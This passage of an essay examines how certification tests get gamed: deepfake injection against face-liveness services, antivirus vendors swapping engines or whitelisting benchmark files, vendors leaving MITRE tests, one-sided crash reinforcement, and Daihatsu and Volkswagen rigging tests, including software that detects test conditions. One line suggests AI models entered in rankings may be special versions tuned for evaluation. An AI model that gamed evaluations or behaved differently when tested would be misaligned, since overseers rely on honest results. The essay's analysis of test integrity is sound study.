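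Carta's diagram of a biometric system marks nine places where an attacker could interfere. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only the first, where a person or object meets the sensor. Leaving the protection of data behind the camera to computer security specialists made sense when the organisation running the system also owned the camera, as with a passport gate. Testing fakes is different work that requires masks and volunteers. But when someone opens a bank account from home, the camera, the phone and everything between them belong to the applicant, who may be the attacker.

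In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested deepfakes against commercial liveness products. They built a tool, LiveBugger, that combined six published deepfake methods and needed only one photograph of the victim. For most of the tests, they sent the deepfake images and videos straight to the online services that vendors sell to app makers. Ordinary replayed pictures and videos succeeded against two Chinese vendors' services between 0% and 4.9% of the time. The best deepfake method succeeded more than 40% of the time against the same vendors' services for checking a silent video.

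One of the other vendors, a German company that the researchers gave the alias BI, had passed tests for "level A and level B" attacks under ISO 30107-3. The deepfakes fooled its basic service 84% of the time and a version that required head movements 82% of the time. The earlier tests covered a different attack, so these figures don't contradict them, but a customer who took the ISO result as general evidence that the product could recognise a live person would have been badly misled.

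With permission from volunteers who held the accounts, Li and colleagues also attacked four widely used apps, including an airline's and an insurer's, and succeeded against all four. The exact percentages are now out of date, since both deepfakes and defences have changed a great deal since 2022.

### How long the standards took

Some authorities knew about the problem before LiveBugger. In 2021, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced a certification scheme for remote identity checks that, according to Carta, required laboratories to attempt injection attacks. The European standards body CEN began work on a specification in September 2021 and published it as CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024, about two years after LiveBugger.

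Biometric Update's *ACCS to offer IAD compliance testing and certification* reports that CLR Labs started offering tests in late 2024. iBeta followed in June 2026, about four years after LiveBugger and five after the French scheme. In a sponsored post in Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), iBeta's assistant director, David Yambay, said that organisations had noticed the threat before they took it seriously. He named a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong as the turning point. He also said that customers were asking for the test and that Europe was moving towards a date by which it would be mandatory.

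ISO is slower still. After a vote that closed in December 2024, it adopted a project for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, and set up a joint group from its biometrics and information security committees to write it, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The first working draft is dated April 2025, and ISO's page for the standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, still lists it as a working draft. iBeta expects publication in 2027. If that date holds, the standard will arrive about five years after LiveBugger and six after France began requiring tests. Yambay attributes the delay to the cooperation and debate that ISO requires. The 2023 edition of ISO's presentation attack standard still does not cover injection.

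The new specification doesn't replace the old standard either. BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the British page for CEN/TS 18099, lists presentation attack testing as out of scope. A buyer therefore needs evidence from both tests, but a vendor that has passed only one can truthfully advertise that result.

Injection testing may adapt better than the face tests as attacks become easier. Carta says that under the European method, the laboratory looks for an attack that works, checks that it can repeat it, and then rates how hard it was. The rating, called attack potential, reflects factors such as the time and expertise required. iBeta works with a cybersecurity company that tries to break into the product in various ways, and any defence that stops an attack counts in the vendor's favour. Yambay thinks the ratings make the method "a little bit future proof", because an attack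 that becomes easier gets a lower score and falls within a lower level of the test. A $300 limit on mask materials doesn't adjust in this way, but the ratings adjust only if a laboratory notices that an attack has become easier and rescores it.

As with fakes tailored to a product, the drawback is that results are harder to compare. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics are discussing a remedy, an internationally recognized minimum list of injection methods. Such a list would give laboratories and regulators a common baseline, but Audette's objection to FIDO's prescribed fakes would also apply to it.

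## Antivirus testing and products tuned to it

Antivirus testers have had a shared minimum list of attacks since the 1990s. In 1993 the WildList Organization International proposed the WildList, a catalogue of malicious software (malware) that security professionals had confirmed was circulating among real users. According to *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), the list addressed a problem with laboratories' own collections, which were often too small or contained files that nobody had checked.

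Virus Bulletin, a British testing organisation, based its VB100 award on the WildList. According to its *VB100 Comparative Review* (2017), a product had to block every file on the list to earn the award. It also had to avoid blocking any file in a set of clean ones.

Vendors knew what was on the list, so a failure was hard to excuse and a pass meant much less. Hawes (2016), in *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit*, reported a "pleasingly high pass rate", with most products having no trouble with either set of files. Avira's business product blocked the entire list without a false alarm in April 2016. Of the previous 12 tests, it had passed nine, failed none and sat out three (Virus Bulletin, 2016).

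The list also went out of date because it was published only once a month. In 2013 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry forum, set up a real-time list for testers who wanted current threats.

### Known files and fresh attacks

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, registered 35 million new malware samples in 2012, according to CRN's *Microsoft Fails Antivirus Tests, Vows Improvements*. Testers have to choose which samples to use, and they usually try to pick common ones using telemetry, the reports that antivirus programs send back from customers' computers. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, ran 19 products against 163,763 samples for its *File Detection Test March 2016*.

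In a file-detection test like that one, the product only has to recognise stored files. In a dynamic test, the laboratory runs the malware or visits a dangerous website, so the product can also block the site or stop the program once it misbehaves. Testers also count false alarms, and the total depends on their counting rules. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015) counts several alarms about one piece of software as one error and ignores alarms about tools for pirating software. AV-TEST gives up to six points each for protection, usability (mainly few false alarms) and performance (how little the product slows the computer).

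Vendors that pass get a logo, which AV-TEST offers for use in publicity and says applies to the tested version at the time of testing. Vendors pay for much of the testing through fees and commissioned reports, although the Austrian state partly funded the "real-world" test that AV-Comparatives (2012) ran with the University of Innsbruck.

Products do worse on fresh attacks than on familiar files. Microsoft reported that its Defender program caught all 20,606 samples of prevalent malware in AV-TEST's early 2020 test, but only 394 of 402 "real-world" attacks. By the rule of three, the miss rate for prevalent malware was below 0.015%. The miss rate for the real-world attacks was 2%, more than a hundred times higher. The gap was wider in percentage points in late 2012, when Microsoft's product missed 9% of 216,000 recent samples and, according to a company statement quoted on Slashdot, 28% of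 100 "zero-day" samples, which are too new for vendors to have prepared for.

Fresh samples stop vendors from memorising the test, but in 2015 the laboratories caught two Chinese companies that had improved their scores in other ways.

### Qihoo 360 and the borrowed engine

Qihoo 360's free antivirus program contained several detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One was Qihoo's own, called QVM, and another was licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender. On 30 April 2015, the three leading laboratories reported in *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* that every version Qihoo had submitted for testing that year had the Bitdefender engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as the laboratories could determine, ordinary users in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on and Bitdefender off by default.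 The laboratories' test data suggested that this gave those users considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. Users could change the settings, but testers use the defaults because most people never change them.

Qihoo had just shared first place in an AV-TEST ranking with Kaspersky and Bitdefender, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*. Its tie with Bitdefender looks less impressive because the Qihoo product tested was running Bitdefender's engine.

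Qihoo first admitted two smaller adjustments. It had pointed the product's online lookups at servers near the laboratories and switched on detection of pirating tools. The second change probably carried little risk at AV-Comparatives, which did not penalise false alarms about such tools, at least under its September 2015 rules. Qihoo did not confirm that the engines differed until it had received several requests. The laboratories revoked all of Qihoo's certifications and rankings for the year so far.

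Qihoo 360 replied that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it had left the outside engine off in the public version because most of its users had weak computers. That's a sensible reason to ship a lighter product, but it doesn't justify having a heavier one tested. The company also said publicly that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign laboratories, because Western tests treated add-ons that are legitimate in China as malware. It then withdrew from the three laboratories' tests, as South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports.

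If the weak computers were the real difficulty, Qihoo could easily have solved it by having each configuration certified separately. By October 2017 Qihoo was back at AV-TEST, which issued one certificate for the product with its default engine and another for the product with the Avira and Bitdefender engines.

### Tencent and the growing whitelist

Qihoo had accused its rivals Baidu and Tencent of similar conduct. The laboratories found that both companies' products contained flags marked with the names of test laboratories. They found no evidence that the flags gave a significant advantage, and they accepted the companies' explanations. But they had checked only the protection tests. AV-TEST then examined its performance test, and within a week it had a case against Tencent.

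Andreas Marx, AV-TEST's chief executive, gave the details in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. The laboratory became suspicious when Tencent's product got much faster from one month to the next. The scanner was skipping, by name, exactly the programs in AV-TEST's speed benchmark, including some obscure ones, and its list of skipped programs grew each month to match the next benchmark. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, the product slowed down significantly.

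John Hawes of Virus Bulletin explained in The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* that the laboratory could not keep its choice of programs secret because Tencent's software constantly sent data from users back to the company. A test machine presumably looked like one more user. Vendors need this kind of feedback to spot new malware, so a laboratory can't cut the connection without making the test less realistic.

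The whitelist also made customers less safe. An attacker who knew about it could give malware the name of a whitelisted program, such as Adobe's PDF reader, and the scanner would ignore it.

The three laboratories said, in a statement quoted in Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015), that the optimisations were in all recent public versions and offered normal users minimal benefit. They promised stricter controls and revoked the "affected" awards. The penalty may have been narrower than some headlines implied. Cluley's *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (2015) quotes a Tencent manager, Wu Bo, who said AV-Comparatives had agreed to leave its awards in place because the problem did not affect its tests. Wu also argued that a large gain in speed was worth a minimal loss of security. That trade might be worthwhile, but users got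 the gain only when they ran the programs used in AV-TEST's benchmark.

Wu made one point that was correct and awkward for the testers: unlike Qihoo, Tencent had submitted exactly the product its customers used.

### What a retail copy reveals

One precaution is to test the copy that ordinary customers get. AV-TEST (2014) already had a rule requiring default settings and the latest public version. Qihoo got round such rules by putting its test configuration on parts of its websites that the laboratories called "ostensibly public". A laboratory that downloaded the product anonymously, from the page that ordinary Chinese customers use, would get the weaker default and could compare it with the submitted copy. The same comparison would expose special versions of AI models entered in rankings.

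Comparing the submitted copy with the retail one would have revealed nothing about Tencent, whose whitelist was in both, because the difference in behaviour came from the laboratory's surroundings. Antivirus veterans discussed this problem in the comments on Cluley's blog post *Anti-virus product caught cheating by independent testing agency*. When a reader suggested buying retail copies, Shane Coursen replied that a scanner could include a routine to recognise laboratory conditions, for example by noticing more than five different viruses in one session.

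Vesselin Bontchev recalled that an old scanner, Dr Solomon's, switched to a faster, less exact method of identification once it had found more than five viruses, on the assumption that it was being tested. Its creator was tired of testers measuring its speed on infected collections when most users' files were clean. Bontchev worried about a less innocent version that would flag every file as suspicious once it detected a test. His remedy was to mix clean files in with the viruses, so that the trick would produce false alarms.

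AV-TEST exposed Tencent by renaming programs, which should have little effect on how long they take to check with a scanner that isn't tuned to the test. This method works well if the tester guesses which clue the product uses to recognize the test. In this case, a sudden improvement in speed gave AV-TEST a reason to look. A vendor that had chosen a subtler clue and a smaller improvement might have avoided detection.

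AMTSO condemned both vendors' conduct. In 2018 it adopted a testing standard that requires testers to notify vendors, publish a test plan and let vendors comment on the results. These rules mainly protect vendors and readers from careless or secretive testers. They do little to stop a vendor from tuning its product to a test, and advance notice may help the vendor do so.

### How much does a missed sample matter?

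Even an honest score may be a poor guide to protection. In the AV-TEST round of late 2012, Microsoft's Security Essentials was one of three products out of 25 to fail certification. Microsoft replied that the test used the wrong malware. According to The Register (2013), the company's Joe Blackbird said that the samples the product missed had affected 0.0033% of its customers. bit-tech's *Microsoft Security Essentials fails AV-TEST again* adds his claim that customers had never encountered 94% of the recent samples it missed.

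A third figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *Microsoft Security Essentials misses AV-Test Certified status* (2013), Microsoft says that 99.997% of its customers hit by zero-day malware had not encountered the samples in the test. But the test used only 100 samples, in a year with 35 million new pieces of malware, and almost any hundred would be absent from almost every computer, whether or not the product could detect them. The laboratory uses the samples to estimate how the product will handle other new malware, much as a pollster uses a thousand voters to estimate the views of millions.

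The objection about the 94% is more serious, because rare files may not represent what customers encounter. Whitney reported Marx's reply that AV-TEST already used telemetry from many vendors and that a test could only be as good as the prevalence data the testers received in time.

Microsoft later commissioned a way to test its argument. For AV-Comparatives' *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Test* (2014), the laboratory took its September 2013 results on 129,253 samples and weighted each miss by how many computers had encountered the file and how common its malware family was. Four of the 21 products show how much this changed:

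| Product | Samples missed | Computers affected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| AVG | 1.7% | 9.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.9% | 3.6 |
| AhnLab | 9.5% | About 30 |

Sophos and AVG missed almost the same share of samples, but AVG's misses affected about 30 times as many computers. Microsoft missed more samples than any other vendor, yet five products had a worse weighted result.

Microsoft's own position in the table deserves some suspicion because the company paid for the analysis and supplied the data. Where it had no data on a file, it assumed the average impact of a rare file, which probably made a product that had missed many unfamiliar files look better than it was. Microsoft also already set its priorities by customer impact, which gave it an advantage under the new measure. The contrast between Sophos and AVG depends less on these choices, and it is good evidence that products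 with similar detection scores can leave customers with very different risks.

### A trial with real users

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues took a more direct approach, modelled on clinical trials. From November 2011 to February 2012, 50 people in Montreal used identical laptops, protected by Trend Micro's OfficeScan, in their daily lives. Every month the researchers checked each laptop with diagnostic tools for anything the product had missed.

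OfficeScan made 95 distinct detections, on 19 of the machines. The researchers found another 20 threats that it had missed, on ten machines. Twelve were unwanted software such as browser toolbars, seven were adware, and one was a fake antivirus program that demanded payment. The product had therefore caught

$$\frac{95}{95 + 20} \approx 83\%$$

of the known threats. If the twelve pieces of unwanted software don't count as misses, the figure rises to 92%. Two commercial laboratories had given the same product 98% and 99% for the same period.

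The 83% is not a fair comparison, because users had unknowingly installed the toolbars themselves and a laboratory might not class them as malware. But a 2% miss rate would mean about two misses among 103 threats, and the researchers found eight even on the narrower count. The true number may be higher, since well-hidden malware could have escaped their tools too. However, the sample was small and uneven, with one user accounting for 28 of the 95 detections, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Trend Micro helped fund the trial, which makes an unflattering result more believable.

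Some of the same researchers later used data from millions of Windows computers and found that antivirus performance varied significantly with the user, the environment and the type of malware. A single laboratory score can't show that variation, however carefully the tester chooses the samples.

### A certificate that lists only the winners

AV-Comparatives also tests antivirus products by trying to switch them off. This matters to companies because an intruder who gains administrator rights often disables the security software first. A product passes only if it blocks every attempt. According to AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Tampering Certification Test 2025* (2025), nine products took part and three failed. The laboratory named the six that passed, including Microsoft's and Kaspersky's, and published reports only on those.

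The testers explained to each vendor that failed how they had disabled its product, so that the vendor could fix the weakness. As with liveness tests, publishing those details would help attackers, and the risk of a public failure might deter vendors from applying. A buyer therefore gets six useful reports that might not otherwise exist. The buyer also learns how many products failed, which iBeta's letters do not disclose.

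The buyer can't identify the three weak products. Suppose 30 vendors sell comparable software. Of the 24 missing from the list, three failed and 21 never entered, so a missing product would have only a one-in-eight chance of having failed. AV-Comparatives could name the three without revealing how it got past their protection, but their customers would then learn of failures that the vendors would much rather keep private.

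The certificate is also narrow in scope. The testers worked only in Windows "user space", where ordinary programs run, and the laboratory claims only that the products are tamper-proof within the tested scope.

### Vendors leave an open test

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes the results of every vendor that takes part in its ATT&CK Evaluations. Each year it imitates particular hacking groups and records what each product detects, without ranking the vendors. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) compares this to an open-book exam, because MITRE announces the threat beforehand and vendors can adjust their products during the test. Even so, average detection was only 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023, with about 30 vendors each year.

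In 2024 MITRE made the test more realistic by adding harmless background activity and more kinds of computer systems. Some vendors responded with special settings that triggered alerts for all sorts of harmless activity. This raised their detection scores, but would have given a real security team more alerts than it could handle. Two-thirds of the 19 participants still detected less than half of what they should have.

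Only 11 vendors took part in 2025, and their average was close to 100%. Most of the weak performers had left, and MITRE had changed the attacks and rebalanced the scoring to favour alerts that a security team could use. The rise is therefore not evidence that the products had improved.

Some well-known vendors left as well. According to *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* (Selvaraj, 2025), Microsoft withdrew in June 2025 to concentrate on its own security programme and products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks (2025) gave similar reasons in September, and Palo Alto Networks mentioned its 100% results in the previous two rounds. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, accepted that the test took vendors a lot of time. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that his team might also have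 made the test too hard and had let its annual forum with vendors lapse.

Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. CrowdStrike took part in 2025 and reported a perfect score, so his criticism is unlikely to reflect resentment over a bad result. Still, it's difficult to tell whether a vendor has outgrown a test or fears a bad result, because in either case it would say it was focusing on its customers.

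MITRE has tried to win vendors back by promising to revive the forum for the 2026 round and, in February 2026, setting up an advisory council. Meanwhile, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Sophos, Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks have joined PIVOT, a competing six-month test programme run by SE Labs in London, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Palo Alto Networks evidently had the resources for an outside test a year after leaving MITRE's, so a shortage of staff time was probably not its only reason for leaving.

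SE Labs' staff imitate known hacking groups and follow each attack to its end, recording whether the product only detected the intruder or stopped the attack before it did serious harm. Vendors see the findings before publication so they can fix weaknesses. Analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester can also examine the underlying evidence, which gives readers a check on the laboratory that neither a VB100 award nor an iBeta letter offers. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

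## Crash tests: lives saved and designs fitted to the test

Unlike security vendors, which could leave MITRE's evaluations when the work or the results no longer suited them, carmakers can't leave the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), because this American non-profit buys most of its test cars from dealers. IIHS's *About our tests* says that manufacturers reimburse the institute only for cars they have asked it to test outside the regular schedule. IIHS tends to choose models with a large market share, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017). It grades each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor and publishes the grade with the model's name.

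Car insurers provide all the institute's funding. They too have a commercial interest in the results, but they benefit from fewer and cheaper injuries and lose no sales when a car gets a poor grade.

Like iBeta, IIHS uses fixed tests and publishes them in great detail. Its *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version VI)* (2017) gives the tolerances for speed and alignment. IIHS readily acknowledges that manufacturers design cars with these tests in mind, since that is how it hopes to make cars safer.

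### The small overlap test

By 2012 nearly all new cars earned a good grade in IIHS's older "moderate overlap" test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, but people still died in frontal crashes. The institute found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars were "small overlap" crashes, in which only a front corner hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle.

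It therefore added a test in which 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This crash is harder to survive because the parts that absorb a crash are concentrated in the middle half of the front end. A blow at the corner misses most of them and goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet.

Engineers grade the car on how far the structure intrudes into the cabin, the forces on a dummy the size of an average man, and the dummy's movement. They put greasepaint on its head and legs to show what they touch. A near miss counts against the car even if the sensors record little, because a taller person might have been hurt. A manufacturer therefore can't get full marks by protecting only people exactly the dummy's size.

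At first, about 10% of the cars tested earned a good grade and 40% earned a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Manufacturers strengthened cabins, extended bumpers and lengthened side airbags, and by 2023 virtually every car tested earned a good grade.

### Deaths in real crashes

Manufacturers could have improved their grades by fitting cars to the test without making them safer on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared, for each grade, the share of drivers killed in police-recorded frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. The comparison adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the car's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

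Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% difference was not statistically significant. This evidence gives a buyer little reason to prefer a good-rated car to an acceptable one.

The 12% probably understates what the test achieved in the crashes it imitates. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every kind of frontal crash. If small overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and the whole benefit fell within that quarter, the reduction there would be

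$$\frac{0.12}{0.25} = 48\%$$

Some of the benefit presumably occurs in other frontal crashes, so the true figure is probably lower. The figure could also be biased in the other direction, because the adjustments that Teoh and Monfort list don't include the car's age or its other safety equipment, and a good-rated car may simply be newer.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated the effect of the institute's front, side and roof tests together. Let E be the proportion by which the death rate in good-rated cars is lower than in other rated cars, and let G be the share of rated cars on the road that are good. The death rate across all rated cars is then proportional to 1 − EG. If G had stayed at its starting value, G<sub>0</sub>, it would have been proportional to 1 − EG<sub>0</sub>. In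 a year with F actual deaths, the number of lives saved is therefore

$$F \times \frac{1 - EG_0}{1 - EG} - F = \frac{F \times E\,(G - G_0)}{1 - EG}$$

For example, if good-rated cars have a 20% lower death rate and their share of cars rose from 10% to 90%, then without that rise there would have been about 195 more deaths for every 1,000 that occurred.

The total for 1999 to 2024 was 48,352 lives saved. The moderate overlap test accounted for 24,920 of them and the side test for 18,224. The driver-side small overlap test, which is newer, accounted for about 3,600.

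These are the institute's estimates of its own achievement, and they rest on the strong assumption that the share of good cars would not have risen without the tests. Federal standards and the government's own crash ratings were improving cars over the same period. Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate the effects by comparing only cars that had certain airbags and stability control, but they didn't adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight. Most of their effectiveness figures are close to those from earlier studies that adjusted for both. Even if the true total were half as large, it would be far better evidence of harm prevented than any liveness or antivirus certificate described so far provides.

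### The passenger's side

While driver-side grades were improving, IIHS staff noticed that some cars had new reinforcements only on the left. For *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, Kelsey Mays of Cars.com asked the major carmakers whether they had strengthened only one side. Honda replied that its cars protected both sides equally. Fiat Chrysler said it designed for real-world safety, not for outside tests. Toyota called the information proprietary, and GM, Nissan and Ford did not answer.

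IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side grades and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good grade there too. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

The Toyota RAV4 was the only vehicle rated poor. Its structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened, so a passenger could have been thrown out. The news report *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* says the RAV4 had also been rated poor on the driver's side in 2013. By the 2015 model, Toyota had raised the driver-side rating to good without making the same improvements for the passenger.

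A visual inspection would have caught only some of these cars. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides once engineers had removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also allowed substantially more intrusion on the right. Their makers had probably used thicker or stronger material on the left, which isn't visible from outside.

The mounts for the steering wheel and pedals give the driver's side some extra bracing, which may account for some of the smaller gaps. As a spot check, IIHS also ran the older moderate (40%) overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4. Both would have earned a good grade, with little difference between left and right. Becky Mueller, who led the study, was not surprised, because other countries, where people drive on the left, run moderate overlap tests on the right side.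 A car sold worldwide therefore has to pass that test on both sides, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

The RAV4's two sides performed almost alike in the crash that testers ran on both sides, but very differently in the crash they ran only on the left. However, the sample is only two cars, and a 40% overlap crash involves more of the main front structure, which may make the two sides perform alike even without foreign tests.

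Toyota broke no rule. David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, said of the driver-side fixes that "we encouraged them to do that in the short term" if it let manufacturers improve more models quickly. For a model several years from its next redesign, a quick fix on the driver's side was better than none, especially since many cars carry no passenger. But a buyer who read that the RAV4 was good in small overlap crashes probably wouldn't have guessed that the grade applied only to the driver's seat.

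IIHS considered testing one side at random, as it already did in its roof tests. A manufacturer that had reinforced only one side on five models would then pass with all five just one time in 32. IIHS instead created a separate passenger-side rating in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award.

IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) gives the first results. The midsize cars aren't strictly comparable with the SUVs, but none of the 13 had a poor or marginal structure on the passenger's side. Mueller said some manufacturers had evidently been paying attention when the institute announced its plans.

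The effect on deaths has so far been small. Schumacher and colleagues credit the passenger-side test with saving 185 lives, and estimate that a good grade lowers the death rate by only 3% for people wearing seat belts. The test is new and there are fewer passengers than drivers, so this estimate is presumably very uncertain. The gap may also have been smaller on the road than it looked in the laboratory.

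The back seat has a similar history. For 27 years the moderate overlap test used only a dummy in the driver's seat, and protection in the back fell behind. In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver. It also replaced its side test, which nearly every car passed, with one that uses 82% more energy. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports that only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned a good grade on the new test. The tests are fixed for any one car, but IIHS changes them once most cars do well.

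### When the manufacturer runs the test

IIHS also accepts some tests that manufacturers run themselves, under conditions set out in its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024). A manufacturer new to IIHS may submit only the passenger-side small overlap test, and only after IIHS has crashed the car on the driver's side and rated it good. IIHS reviews the video and sensor data, sets the grade, and then destroys the detailed data. It promised occasional audit tests when it introduced passenger-side ratings.

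Relying on the manufacturer is much more common in type approval, which many countries require before a manufacturer can mass-produce a model for sale. In the European Union, the manufacturer chooses which national authority to apply to and pays a technical service to carry out or witness the tests. In Japan, a government laboratory examines the application, but some of the evidence comes from the manufacturer's own tests. A panel of Japan's transport ministry, MLIT (2024), explains that checking every car individually would be inefficient, so the government approves the design and the manufacturer promises to build all the other cars the same way. The approval is therefore worth little if the cars the factory builds differ from the one tested.

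### Daihatsu

In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, admitted that it had altered cars for a side-impact test. According to Insurance Journal's *Toyota-Subsidiary Daihatsu Rigged Safety Tests for 88,000 Cars* (2023), staff had cut a notch in the door trim to make it less likely to break with a sharp edge when the airbag inflated. The cars Daihatsu sold had no notch. The company learned of the alteration from an internal report (Daihatsu, 2023), not from an approval authority.

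A month later, Daihatsu admitted another substitution. Two hybrid models needed data from the driver's side for a test in which the side of the car hits a pole, but the company had submitted data from the passenger's side. Daihatsu later tested the driver's side itself and found that it also met the standard.

An outside committee then found 174 more irregularities across 25 test categories and 64 models, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Fortune (2023) dates the oldest to 1989. Daihatsu stopped shipping every model it had developed that was still in production.

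The ministry's own inspectors confirmed 142 acts of misconduct that Daihatsu had reported for the Japanese market and found 14 more, nine of which involved altered test cars, according to MLIT's findings of January 2024. The ministry revoked the approval of three small trucks, all versions of the Daihatsu Gran Max. Jiji Press' *ダイハツの型式指定取り消し 認証不正、トラック3車種* (2024) reports that staff had rigged the airbags in the test vehicles to inflate on a timer. In a production vehicle, a sensor has to detect the crash and trigger the airbag. The rigged test could show whether an airbag protected the dummy when it inflated on time, but not whether the sensor would trigger it on time.

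MLIT retested 45 models, and its final results of June 2024 show that 42 met the standards. The three that failed were the trucks that had lost their approval over rigged airbags, but they failed the retest because they could leak fuel after a rear impact. Daihatsu's staff had told themselves that their shortcuts did no harm. For most models they seem to have been right, but they could not know which ones without doing the tests properly.

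The panel found no case of a manager at Daihatsu ordering the misconduct. It blamed rigid schedules, managers who left approval work to junior staff, and a culture in which those staff couldn't report problems. When the ministry told 85 companies to check their own records, Toyota, Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki also reported misconduct. Toyota listed seven models and said there was nothing more to report, but inspectors then found another seven.

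In an earlier Japanese scandal, which began at Nissan in 2017, companies had let unqualified workers carry out final checks on new cars. Managers hid this from inspectors by sending those workers away from the line on days when the ministry visited. The ministry responded with unannounced visits. After the Daihatsu scandal, the panel proposed testing approved cars taken from the production line and checking manufacturers with weak internal controls more often.

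That would catch a notch in a door or an airbag on a timer, because neither is present in a production car. IIHS gets the same protection by buying its test cars from dealers. Neither approach would have caught the RAV4's one-sided reinforcement, which was in every car sold.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's cheating was also built into every car sold. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. Laboratories run that test with the car on rollers, at set speeds for a set time. The software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During the test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road, the software weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

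The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three U.S. felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

As with Tencent's antivirus scanner, changing the conditions that the product recognised exposed the trick. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the American limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by 5 to 20, although both had met it on the rollers.

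Even then, regulators waited more than a year for an explanation. Volkswagen recalled the cars in December 2014 for what it presented as a software repair, but California's regulator retested them and found that the repair had achieved little. The company admitted what the software did only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an answer. Japan's ministry now also tests diesel cars on the road with portable equipment.

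### Why crash tests saved lives anyway

Manufacturers adapted in all of these cases, but the easiest way to pass differed. IIHS crashed cars from dealers, so manufacturers that wanted a better grade had to build cars that held up better in that crash. Daihatsu's staff could alter the test car, and Volkswagen could program its cars to meet emissions limits only on the test rollers.

Crash tests also differ from security tests because a tree does not adapt to a car's design. Suppose that small overlap crashes on the left and right are equally common and equally deadly, and that reinforcing one side halves the deaths on that side. A manufacturer that reinforces only the left prevents a quarter of the deaths, because cars still hit trees on the left as often as before. An attacker who knew which side was weak would always strike there, and the reinforcement would prevent no deaths. Someone trying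 to fool a liveness detector can choose where to attack in the same way, so a pass on a fixed test may be worth much less against that person than it has been on the road.

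## Laboratories and auditors chosen by the party they test

Unlike IIHS, which insurers fund, iBeta and many other testers depend on fees from the companies whose products they test. Hardly anyone repeats a test after a product passes, so it's difficult to find out how often testers are lenient to keep a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure the pollution from industrial plants. The four economists ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and arranged for repeat tests on a large scale.

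### The Gujarat trial

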